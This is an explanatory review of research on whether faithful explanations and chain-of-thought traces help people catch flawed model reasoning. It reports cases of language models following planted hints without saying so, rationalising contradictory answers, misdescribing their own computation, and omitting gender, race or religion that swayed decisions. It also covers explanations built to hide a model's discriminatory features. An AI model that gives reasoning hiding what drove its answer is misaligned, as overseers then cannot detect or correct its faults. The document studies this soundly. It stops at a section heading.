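# Do more faithful explanations help people catch a model's bad reasoning?

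## Faithful explanations and how error detection is measured

Developers often attach explanations to the outputs of machine-learning models. Some explanations highlight the words or pixels that counted most, and others give a sentence or two of justification. Many current language models also write a *reasoning trace* (or chain of thought), which is step-by-step text that comes before the answer. One purpose of these explanations is oversight. A person who can see why a model gave an answer should be better able to notice when the answer, or the reasoning behind it, is bad. An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what actually drove the output. Researchers have worked hard to make explanations more faithful, hoping that readers will then catch more bad reasoning. Whether readers do so has to be tested, and the result depends a good deal on what counts as catching it.

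Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe a language model that received a trigonometry problem together with the remark "the answer is 4". The model wrote a multi-step derivation that reached 4 through invented arithmetic. It said that a cosine came to 0.8 and that 4/5 is also 0.8, so the result is 4. Analysis of the model's internals indicated that these steps had little effect on the answer, which came from the hint. The derivation didn't mention the hint. A reader who knows trigonometry might notice the bad arithmetic, but no reader could learn from the text that the model had taken the answer from the prompt, and one who doesn't know trigonometry would see a tidy solution.

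### Faithful, plausible, correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe *faithfulness* as how accurately an explanation represents the model's true reasoning process. *Plausibility* is how convincing a reader finds the explanation, whether or not it is faithful. *Correctness* is whether the answer is right and the steps are valid. When researchers approximate a complicated model with a simpler one, *fidelity* is the share of cases in which the two give the same output, though they can do so using different features. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds *utility*, which is whether the explanation helps its user do something, such as make a more accurate decision.

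Models sometimes give explanations that are faithful but badly reasoned, or well reasoned but unfaithful. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) asked models that read images which of two objects was closer to the camera, and planted a hint towards the wrong one. One model worked out that the hint made no spatial sense, wrote that it would follow the hint anyway, and gave the wrong answer. Its explanation was faithful, but its reasoning was bad. Barez and colleagues cite work showing an unfaithful explanation from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was adding 36 and 59. The model used something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size alongside a calculation of the digits. When asked how it got the answer, it described the carrying method that children learn at school, which is valid and gives the right sum but is not the method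 it had used.

Faithful explanations of wrong reasoning are common enough to make up most of one category in a study of labelled traces. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) re-examined a public benchmark of 1,304 such traces. One of its four categories holds 281 traces, 249 of them labelled faithful. Only one of the 281 reached the right answer, 200 reached a wrong one, and the benchmark's software could not read an answer in the other 80.

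Definitions differ on whether a faithful explanation must also be correct. Barez and colleagues call a trace faithful only if it is both procedurally sound and true to the model's process. Separating faithfulness from correctness is more useful for studying oversight, because an overseer would want to see a faithful account of bad reasoning.

### What there is to catch

In another example from Barez and colleagues, a model must find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. It calculates the hypotenuse, 13 cm, and adds the sides to get 30 cm. If the prompt includes the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32", the model may copy the 32 into its last step without saying where it came from. There are then three separate faults: the answer is wrong, the last line of the written reasoning is wrong, and the model copied the total instead of adding. A reader can find the wrong total by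 adding the sides, without a faithful explanation.

Suppose instead that the planted line had given the correct answer, 30. The model could still have copied it, even though the answer would be right and every written step valid. Checking the answer and the working would not reveal the copying. Short of running experiments on the model, the reader can learn how it decided only from an explanation that reports it. Faithfulness therefore bears most directly on flaws in the decision. Such flaws matter even when the answer is right, because a model that copies will copy again when the line is false.

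Faithfulness is less closely tied to catching wrong answers. A trace that mentions a suspicious hint gives the reader a reason to check the answer, but an unfaithful argument that is easy to verify might help as much or more. When readers look for flaws in the written reasoning, faithfulness mostly affects what a flaw implies about the answer. Barez and colleagues describe traces in which a model writes 16 for a hypotenuse that should be 13, then uses 13 a few lines later without comment. A reader who flags the 16 has found a real error in the text but would be wrong to reject the answer because of it.

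Jacovi and Goldberg list three reasons people want explanations: to dispute a decision, to debug a model, and to take advice from it. A person contesting a decision in court or a developer looking for a defect needs to know what the model relied on. Someone taking advice often doesn't need to know this, as long as the answer is right.

### Testing faithfulness without people

Most evidence on faithfulness involves no human readers. Researchers alter something and watch what the model does.

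The simplest alteration is to remove part of the explanation. If an explanation highlights certain words as decisive, researchers can delete or mask them and see whether the output changes. For reasoning traces, Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut each trace off after each successive sentence and recorded the answer the model gave from the shortened text. Once the answer stopped changing, they took the remaining sentences to be *post-hoc*, meaning written after the conclusion was fixed. They noted that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, though it has more ways to be unfaithful.

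Another way to measure faithfulness is to plant a cause and look for it in the explanation. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with twelve open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question first without a hint and then with a hint towards a wrong option, such as a professor's supposed opinion or tags that looked like a leaked answer key. If the model switched to the hinted option, Young counted the hint as an influence, and another language model judged whether the reasoning trace acknowledged it. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose traces acknowledge the hint.

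Another test of an explanation is whether it lets someone predict what the model will do on altered inputs, a property known as *simulatability*. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", which did not match how the arithmetic used them. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30 attempts. Someone could predict this drop from an explanation that attributes the error to the names, but not from one that attributes it to weak arithmetic.

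Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether three tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable form helped predictors foresee the effect of such edits. The predictors did no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools' output usually included both the cause and the behaviour but rarely connected them. For one tool, the output contained an explicit statement that one caused the other for 0.6% of the claims where the edit did matter. The predictors were AI models, so the results don't show how well people would predict from the same material.

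### How often traces leave out the cause

The best-known early result is from 2023, on models long since superseded. Turpin and colleagues arranged the answer options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 began to favor that letter, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' written reasoning never mentioned the ordering. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put six kinds of hint in questions for two newer reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

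The traces of Young's twelve models acknowledged the hint more often, in 69.7% of 10,276 influenced answers, with rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. Traces acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key in 79.4% of cases, a professor's opinion in 53.9%, and a claim about the model's own earlier answer in 35.5%. Part of the improvement over the 2025 results probably comes from the wording, since Young's hints were blunter than those of Chen and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1, tested in both studies, went from 39% to 74.8%.

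The measured rate of faithfulness also depends on the scoring method. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 traces in three ways and got rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. The lowest rate came from a judge that required the argument to rest on the hint, while the middle one came from a word-matching method that accepted a bare mention. For the professor's opinion, the strictest and most lenient methods differed by 43 points. The model that ranked first of the twelve on the lenient method came seventh on the strict one. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little without knowing how strictly the researchers defined acknowledgement.

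The most recent figures are from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that repeated the hint test in 2026 on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family. All thirty followed wrong hints some of the time, although Anthropic had suggested in its reports on some Claude models that the test no longer worked because newer models had largely stopped using hints. The GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often, and they rarely mentioned the hints. Every model was more likely to acknowledge a hint that pointed to a wrong answer than one that pointed to a right answer, with a median gap of about 34 points.

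That last finding is a problem for oversight, because when a hint leads to the right answer, only the explanation could reveal the copying. The results are uncertain, though, partly because some of those models might have reached the right answer on a second try anyway. Dropping the questions where that happened cut the median gap to 19 points. Also, only a summary of the trace is available for the newest models, and Redwood Research could not reproduce the published DeepSeek-R1 figures.

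All of this relies on planted hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful traces in ordinary questions. They used 4,834 pairs such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. When asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and correctly said no in 198 of 200 attempts. With the places swapped, it wrongly said no in 126 of 200. In one of those attempts it changed its argument to suit the answer, saying that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Under a fairly strict criterion, the rate of such contradictions ran from 0.04% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13% for GPT-4o-mini. Some flagged pairs may not be rationalisation, since rewording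 a question might also change which facts a model recalls, but Arcuschin and colleagues found signs of a bias towards one answer inside the models before the reasoning began.

Those rates are much lower than the hint results, but the two measure different things. The hint studies include only answers that a hint demonstrably changed, and measure how often the trace omits the hint. Arcuschin and colleagues count contradictions among all the pairs they asked about, most of which contained nothing in particular to cause an error.

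Researchers disagree about how much an omission proves. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace compresses a large computation into a short text and is bound to leave things out, so a missing hint may show incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests. METR, in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, suggests treating the trace as a scratchpad for hard problems rather than as a narrative. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites supporting evidence that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs them to reach the answer, which is often not the case for multiple-choice questions. These are good reasons not to apply the hint-test figures to every use of a trace, but a reader looking for the hint still can't find it in a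 trace that omits it, whether the omission is called incompleteness or unfaithfulness.

### Measuring whether people catch it

Once people enter the experiment, the natural thing to count is how many faults they find. The *detection rate* is the share of faulty cases that readers flag as faulty. Taken alone it is easy to inflate, because a reader who flags everything scores 100%. One also needs the *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound cases that readers flag. Signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists use for judgements on uncertain evidence, combines the two into a measure of *sensitivity*:

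d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means readers flag faulty and sound cases equally often. Higher values mean they tell the two apart better, regardless of their general tendency to flag cases, which is called *response bias*. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue for applying this framework to how people who oversee AI detect both inaccurate and unfair outputs.

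An invented example shows why the distinction matters. Readers judge 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 69 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Right answers flagged | 31 of 100 | 16 of 100 |
| d′ | 0.496 + 0.496 = 0.99 | 0 + 0.994 = 0.99 |

With the explanation, readers accept more right answers (84 instead of 69) and more wrong ones (50 instead of 31), but their ability to tell the two apart is unchanged. Accepting a model's output when it is wrong is called *overreliance*.

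Other common measures would be misleading here. Overall accuracy falls from 69% to 67% in this balanced set. If only one answer in ten were wrong, as with a fairly good model, the same readers' accuracy would rise from 69% to about 81%, and the explanation would appear very helpful. An explanation that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones might raise detection to 84% while leaving false alarms at 31%, for a d′ of about 1.5.

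Researchers cannot calculate d′ from every experiment. They need people's responses to both sound and faulty cases, so a study that shows people only errors is not enough. They also need to know which cases are faulty. An answer key identifies wrong answers, but when the fault lies in how the model decided, researchers usually have to plant it themselves.

Self-reported trust is not a substitute for these measurements. In the example above, readers would quite likely say that the explanation made them trust the model more, and they would behave accordingly, yet they would be no better at finding errors. A trust rating is usually one number for the whole system, so it doesn't separate the times the system was right from the times it was wrong. A plausible explanation can also raise trust without being faithful. Sun warns of this danger, writing that unfaithful explanations may give users "unjustified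 confidence".

### From the explanation to the judgement

For a gain in faithfulness to change what a person decides, several things have to happen in order.

An explanation can help a person catch a model's bad reasoning only if the fault appears in the part they see. Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compared reasoning traces with the final answers that users read, in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. In 55.4% of these cases, the trace contained words relating to the hint but the answer did not. In another 11.8%, neither did.

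The person then has to read the trace. In *Lie to Me*, the median trace length ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens (words or pieces of words) depending on the model, and a hint may take up one sentence of a trace.

A faithful explanation can still contain information that its readers miss. Jacovi and Goldberg studied systems in which one component highlights words in a text and another classifies the text from those words alone. The highlighted words are a faithful explanation by construction, because the classifier sees nothing else. But the first component can encode its own verdict in the positions of the highlights, for instance by marking the start of the text for one class and the end for another. When Jacovi and Goldberg tried to recover one system's verdicts on film reviews from the positions alone, with the words removed, they succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They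 use the term "Trojan explanations" for such cases, where the explanation contains information in a form that ordinary readers wouldn't think to look for.

A reader who understands the explanation must still recognise that the reasoning is faulty. Someone who does not program may think it sensible for a model to rely on the names "max" and "min", and relying on a Stanford professor can also look sensible. The reader must then reject the answer or report the problem, and whether they do so depends on response bias as well as on what they have noticed.

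A rough calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how many faults can go uncaught. Suppose each of the last four steps succeeds 80% of the time, given that the one before it did. If 70% of explanations contain the fault, about 29% of faults end in a correct objection. If every explanation contains it, the figure rises to 41%. A 30-point increase in faithfulness therefore raises detection by 12 points, assuming readers are good at everything else.

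## When an explanation leaves out a feature the model used

Researchers can control quite directly whether the fault appears in the explanation, which is one step in that chain. They can keep a model fixed, show some readers an explanation that lists a suspect feature and others one that omits it, and compare the verdicts. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) did this in *How do I fool you?* with law students and a model that predicted which defendants were risky to release on bail.

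### The bail experiment

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go free until the trial or must wait in jail. By law, the judge should release only people who are unlikely to flee or commit another crime. Lakkaraju and Bastani had records on about 32,000 defendants whom courts had released, with 37 features for each, including age, race, rent payments and criminal record. They first asked 47 law students which features a model should use and which it should ignore. The students clearly chose race and gender as features to ignore. The features they most wanted a model to use were previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

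Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring jail history and missed court dates. It was a short set of if-then rules, one of which classed African American men who did not pay rent as risky. It correctly classified about 83% of the defendants held back for testing. Because people could read the rules, Lakkaraju and Bastani could also find out what students thought of the model when they knew exactly how it worked.

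They also produced three explanations of the model. Each was another set of if-then rules, which software had fitted to reproduce the model's outputs, with different restrictions on the features it could contain. All three had nearly the same fidelity to those outputs. Forty-one of the students each saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, with a warning that the explanations showed correlations and not causes. The students then said whether they would "trust the underlying model enough to deploy it".

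| What the student saw | Race and gender listed | Jail history and missed court dates listed | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with both kinds of feature | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with neither kind | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with approved features only | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

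The students' written reasons were mostly about whether race and gender appeared. Only about ten students saw each version, so the 9.1% and the 10% are probably one student each, and the difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. The gap between the versions with race and gender and the versions without them is much too wide to be chance.

The explanation in the second row was not very faithful, because it listed jail history and missed court dates, which the model ignored. It still led nearly everyone to the same verdict as the real rules did, because it included race and gender, the two features that students objected to. For this judgement, an explanation had to be faithful about those two features, and its other inaccuracies hardly mattered.

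The experiment measured willingness to deploy a model, which is not quite the same as detecting a fault. No student saw a sound model, so there is no false-alarm rate and no way to calculate d′ from the results. If a second model actually followed the approved rules in the last row, a perfectly faithful explanation of it would be the same text that 88% of students accepted for the discriminatory model. Readers of that text could not tell the two models apart however carefully they read, so their d′ would be zero.

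### How a perfect match can mislead

Fidelities of 97% to 99% leave some room for error, and one might hope that a perfect match would rule out this kind of deception. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that it doesn't. Let x₁ be a feature that readers approve of and x₂ one that they object to. Suppose that x₁ follows a bell curve centred on zero and that x₂ always has the same value as x₁. The model and its explanation are:

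Model: B(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₂ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

Explanation: E(x₁, x₂) = 1 if x₁ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

B and E can give different outputs only if one feature is negative and the other is not, which never happens while the two are equal. Fidelity is therefore 100%, even though the model never uses x₁ and the explanation leaves out x₂. Checking against real cases would not expose the difference. Someone would have to make up a case, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, and run the model on it.

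Real features are rarely identical, so Lakkaraju and Bastani also give a more general condition. A misleading explanation is sure to exist if

L + 2ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊

where each term is a share of cases:

- L is how often the best readable explanation, free to mention any feature, disagrees with the model.
- ε_R is how often the best model built without the objectionable features disagrees with the original. It is small if the remaining features make up for the missing ones, as when a zip code gives away a person's race.
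- ε_A is the fidelity lost when an explanation of that restricted model must leave out the objectionable features as well. It should be close to zero, since the restricted model doesn't use them.
- ε₊ is the largest error that the reader will tolerate.

With invented values of 1%, 1% and 0.5% for the first three terms, the left side is 3.5%. A reader who accepts 95% fidelity could then receive an explanation that omits the objectionable features entirely. This becomes easier the more closely the other features correlate with race.

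An explanation that doesn't mention race can also have high fidelity if race changes only a few of the model's decisions. This might partly account for the 98.2% fidelity in the bail experiment. That would not be very reassuring, because the 1.8% of defendants on whom the explanation and the model disagreed might be the people whose race had decided the outcome.

Lakkaraju and Bastani suggest letting readers question the model instead of giving them one fixed explanation. Six of the 47 students, who had not taken part in the main comparison, used a tool that could answer questions such as how the model treats defendants of different races, with rules broken down by race. Only one of the six trusted the model afterwards. This is weak evidence because the group was so small and had no comparison group, and a tool like this mainly helps someone who already thinks to ask about race.

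### Adding accurate but irrelevant information

Giving people more to look at can also have the opposite effect. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) used data on 20,000 candidates for the American bar exam, which law graduates must pass to practise. Their model used only race and gender, and predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. Because most candidates had passed, it was right 93.7% of the time, slightly below the 94.8% for a model that predicts everyone will pass.

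The 83 participants, whom Correll and colleagues recruited online, each looked at eight candidates and judged whether each would pass. There were three groups:

- The Baseline group (28 people) saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note about who had developed the model.
- The Model group (27 people) also saw statistics on the model's accuracy.
- The Everything group (28 people) saw all of this together with charts of how the candidate compared with others on each feature, and short profiles of three similar candidates with their real exam results.

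People in the Everything group agreed with 82.6% of the model's predictions, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. Their rate of overreliance was 89.3%, compared with 75.3%. Their trust score for the model was 25.3, compared with 16.8 in the Baseline group. When asked to rate the model's fairness across races on a seven-point scale, the Baseline group averaged 3.9 and the other two groups each averaged 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics differed in the same direction, but the differences were not statistically significant.

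In their written comments, 12 of the 28 people in the Baseline group raised a problem with race or gender, a larger share than in the groups that saw more. Nobody worked out what the model used, though three people came close, for example by naming race along with family income.

Everything on the screen was true, but none of it described how the model reached its predictions. Charts of grades and test scores suggested that the model had weighed them. The profiles of similar candidates showed their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail. The accuracy figure looked impressive because participants didn't know how many candidates passed. Correll and colleagues chose these items deliberately, following techniques other researchers had described for building trust.

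No group saw an explanation that identified race and gender as the only features the model used, so the result does not show that faithful explanations backfire. The disclosures that failed covered the data and the model's overall performance. The six law students who explored the bail model could get answers about its rules, which may be why they became more suspicious rather than less. The effect on agreement is better supported than the fairness finding, which is fairly fragile because it comes from groups of fewer than thirty people and only one of the four questions gave a clear difference.

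### Naming gender or only a proxy for it

An explanation can list the feature a model used and still leave readers unaware of a bias if that feature is a *proxy*, meaning it stands in for another feature. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues studied this in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), with 350 people and a model that predicted whether applicants would repay small loans on time. The loans came from a real lending site, but Goyal and colleagues invented the applicants' genders and assigned them so that women had repaid late more often.

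The model used gender directly for some participants. For the rest, it used the applicant's university and counted women's colleges against the applicant. Some participants in each version also saw a bar chart showing how far each feature pushed the prediction towards "complete" or "late". The charts came directly from the weights of a simple model, so they were faithful in both versions.

Each participant judged ten applicants, five men and five women. The model predicted that three of the men and two of the women would repay on time. The researchers did not mention fairness until afterwards. When the model used gender, people with the chart rated the model 0.89 points less fair than people without it, and they more often gave unfairness as a reason for disagreeing. When the model used the university, the chart made no significant difference to either measure.

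That is roughly what one would expect, but the participants' decisions are harder to explain. In both versions, the charts made those decisions less fair. Charts that showed gender lowered the share of women whom participants expected to repay on time by 13 percentage points, and charts that showed the university lowered it by 7 points. Predictions for men did not change significantly. Some people wrote that they had tried to ignore gender, but one accepted a prediction in a man's favour because the AI rated men as more likely to repay. Participants who saw the university charts often adopted the model's assessment of the colleges. One wrote of an applicant from a women's college that she "didn't go to a good college". The charts made the bias easier to see, at least when they showed gender, but they also gave people reasons to go along with it.

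Goyal and colleagues estimate that the charts also improved accuracy. This should not count for much, because the estimate includes the invented link between gender and repayment that the researchers added to the data. Someone who rates women lower therefore gets some credit for accuracy by reproducing that bias.

Before a second set of ten applicants, the researchers told participants that the model had accepted women at about 65% of the rate for men, below the usual 80% threshold in American discrimination law. Some participants in the university version also learned which colleges were mostly attended by women. Among people with university charts, learning both facts lowered the fairness rating by 0.66 points and raised favourable predictions for women by 10 percentage points. People without charts also rated the model as less fair after learning both facts, but their decisions did not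 become significantly fairer. They could not see where the bias had entered a particular prediction.

People did better with both the chart and the disclosure than with the chart alone. Compared with having neither, having both helped them recognise the bias but did not make their decisions significantly fairer. The disclosure seems mostly to have undone the harm from the chart. It also relied on information that a faithful explanation of the university model could not have supplied. That model had no information about gender, so somebody had to know separately that the colleges were women's colleges.

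### The same recommendations with different reasons

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) found that gendered explanations could push decisions the other way. Their 600 participants read 14 short biographies, each with an AI recommendation, and decided whether the person was a professor or a teacher. One group saw highlighted words from a model that used only job-related vocabulary, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". Another saw highlighted words from a model that used only vocabulary associated with gender, including pronouns and "husband" but also less obvious words such as "dance" and "engineering". A third group saw no highlighting.

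Both models gave the same recommendation for every biography, and both mislabelled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors. On a five-point scale, participants rated the model that used job-related words at 3.53 for fairness and the one that used gendered words at 2.54. This is close to a real example of the proof with two correlated features, since the models used different words to reach identical outputs and participants judged them by those words. Here, though, both explanations were faithful. The model rated fairer did not use the gendered words, but it still made the same stereotyped mistakes.

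People who saw gendered words highlighted overrode more recommendations than people who saw job-related words highlighted, but they were no better at choosing which ones to override. Participants were right 59.5% of the time without highlighting, 58.0% with gendered words highlighted and 56.9% with job-related words highlighted, and the differences were not significant. Participants who gave the lowest fairness ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest, but their ratio of good overrides to bad ones was no better.

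The extra overriding still made the errors more equal between women and men. Without highlighting, participants mistook women professors for teachers 19.3 percentage points more often than they did men professors. Highlighting gendered words cut the gap to 9.7 points, partly because participants mistook more of the men. Highlighting job-related words widened it. The gendered explanations spread the mistakes more evenly but did not reduce them, so whether they helped depends on the aim.

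It is unclear why seeing gender led to less fair decisions about loans and more equal ones about occupations. One possible reason, which neither study tested, is that the loan charts showed gender as one bar among several, so people who objected to it could still find other reasons to agree with the model. In the biographies, all the highlighted words were gendered, so people who objected had little else to rely on. People in both studies considered the model less fair when they could see it using gender, but neither study found that this helped them tell its good recommendations from its bad ones.

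### What language models leave out

In all of these experiments, the researchers had built the model, so they knew which features it used. With a language model, researchers have to infer this from its behaviour. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman with slightly different strengths. GPT-3.5 preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the other applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personality, but never gender.

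To measure such omissions, Matton and colleagues use a second language model to pick out the concepts in a question, such as the applicants' ages, and to rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They then calculate how much the answers move:

causal effect = average of D_KL(answers after the change ‖ answers before)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of answers have the same proportions and grows as the proportions differ more. They also record how often the model's explanations cite the concept as a reason. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these two quantities across concepts. It is 1 if the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects and around 0 if they are unrelated.

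They applied this to 30 questions from a test of social bias, sampling 50 answers per question from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both GPT models' explanations consistently left out people's social identity, such as their race, gender or wealth, however much it had affected the answers, and consistently cited what the people were doing. Claude's explanations had no such clear pattern.

In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale, and the model must say which of them is incompetent. Wealth had a causal effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers, but its explanations never cited wealth. They always cited the men's tasks, which had an effect of only 0.03. GPT-4o nearly always answered that the question could not be settled and gave its ambiguity as the reason, but when the researchers removed the references to wealth, it often chose the man who was asking for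 help. The mention of wealth seems to have triggered a trained caution about stereotypes rather than straightforward prejudice. GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help when he was the rich one, and it didn't mention wealth as a reason either.

GPT-3.5 still had the higher faithfulness score on this question, 0.72 compared with −0.34 for GPT-4o, because the men's tasks did affect its answers. But for someone looking for social bias, GPT-3.5's omission is arguably the worse of the two. A single faithfulness score can't show this, for much the same reason that the fidelity figures in the bail experiment couldn't.

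Matton and colleagues tested no human readers, and their models are now old. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave job, loan and university applications that differed in one attribute to seven models from 2025, and found similar omissions in their written reasoning. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women and five favoured applicants with Black-sounding names, by roughly three to five percentage points, but they seldom or never cited gender or race as a reason. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details much more often than the others. On loan applications it sometimes called these details irrelevant, which would be little help to a reader if they had affected the decision.

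These researchers did not test whether people notice the omissions, but one of their examples suggests that noticing could be hard. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 two loan applications with identical finances but different sentences about the applicant's religion. It rejected one on the stated grounds that the applicant's debts were too high relative to income, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision had flipped. A loan officer would normally see only one of the two replies, which would contain a relevant argument about debt and no sign that religion had played a part.

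## Do methods that score higher on faithfulness help people more?

The law students who judged the bail model saw obviously different explanations, since some listed race and others didn't. Researchers who develop explanation methods usually work with finer differences. They score each method's faithfulness with an automatic test, adjust the method until it scores higher, and generally assume that people will find it more useful. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) checked this assumption in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, with 1,150 people and six methods for explaining image classifiers.

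All six methods produce *feature attributions*, which score the parts of an input by how much they mattered to the output. For a photograph, the result is a heatmap. Saliency measures how much a tiny change to each pixel would alter the model's score, and Gradient × Input multiplies that by the pixel's own value. SmoothGrad averages Saliency maps over noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds up the same kind of measurement at steps between a blank image and the real one. Occlusion covers one patch at a time and records how the score changes. Grad-CAM uses a late layer of the network, which represents the image only as a coarse grid, so its heatmaps are smooth blobs.

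### Learning to predict a classifier

Each participant studied five images together with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on seven new images. They did this three times. Some people saw heatmaps while they studied, but nobody saw one for the test images, because a heatmap can give away the output without teaching anything about the model. Colin and colleagues measured how useful a method was with a ratio:

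Utility-K = accuracy after K images studied with explanations ÷ accuracy after K images studied without them

Accuracy here means agreement with the model, whether or not the model was right. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

In the first task, a model had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. This is a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. The second task used leaves from two plant families that people can't separate by shape, and participants had to work out which details the model relied on. The third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and a model that often confused the two. In the husky and fox tasks, the model was wrong on half of the images, so someone who just named the animal would match its answer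 about half the time. After removing people who failed attention checks, Colin and colleagues analysed data from 242, 240 and 241 participants in the three tasks.

In the husky task, people who had studied five images with Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 77.6% of the model's outputs, compared with 55.7% for people who had studied without heatmaps. Utility-5 is 77.6 ÷ 55.7 = 1.39. The ratios after the second and third sessions were 1.29 and 1.34, and the combined score was 1.34. The table gives the combined score for every method, and a dagger marks statistically significant improvements over no explanation.

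| Heatmap | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34† | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22† | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20† | 1.13† | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11† | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13† | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control, unrelated to the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Several methods helped people find the background shortcut on huskies, the gains on leaves were smaller, and no method helped on foxes. The ranking also changed between tasks, with Saliency tied for last of the six methods on huskies and tied for first on leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because Saliency maps are grainy. Scattered dots don't clearly show that a model uses a whole snowy background, but they can pick out a leaf's veins or edge, while Grad-CAM's blobs are too coarse to show such detail.

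### The deletion score

Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness with the *deletion score*, the most common test for heatmaps. Software removes pixels in order, starting with those the heatmap ranks highest, and records the model's score for its original answer at each step. If the heatmap has found the pixels that mattered, that score should drop sharply early on. The deletion score is the area under the resulting curve, so a lower number indicates a more faithful heatmap.

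The deletion scores did not predict which methods were useful. They also did not explain the failure on foxes, where the heatmaps were no less faithful than elsewhere. If anything, the relation may have been negative, because the methods that helped least with huskies and leaves were among those that scored highest on faithfulness. Two other automatic measures of faithfulness did not predict usefulness any better.

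Colin and colleagues conclude that making heatmaps more faithful does not by itself make them more useful, and that focusing too heavily on faithfulness may even do harm. The claim about harm rests on very little data. They tested six methods, four of them variations on the same gradient calculation, and any of these methods helped in only two tasks. The methods' heatmaps also look different from one another, which may affect people more than a small difference in faithfulness.

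The larger problem is that the deletion score may not measure faithfulness well. The scores would fail to predict usefulness if faithfulness made no difference to people, but also if it mattered a great deal and the scores were mostly noise.

### Whether the score measures faithfulness

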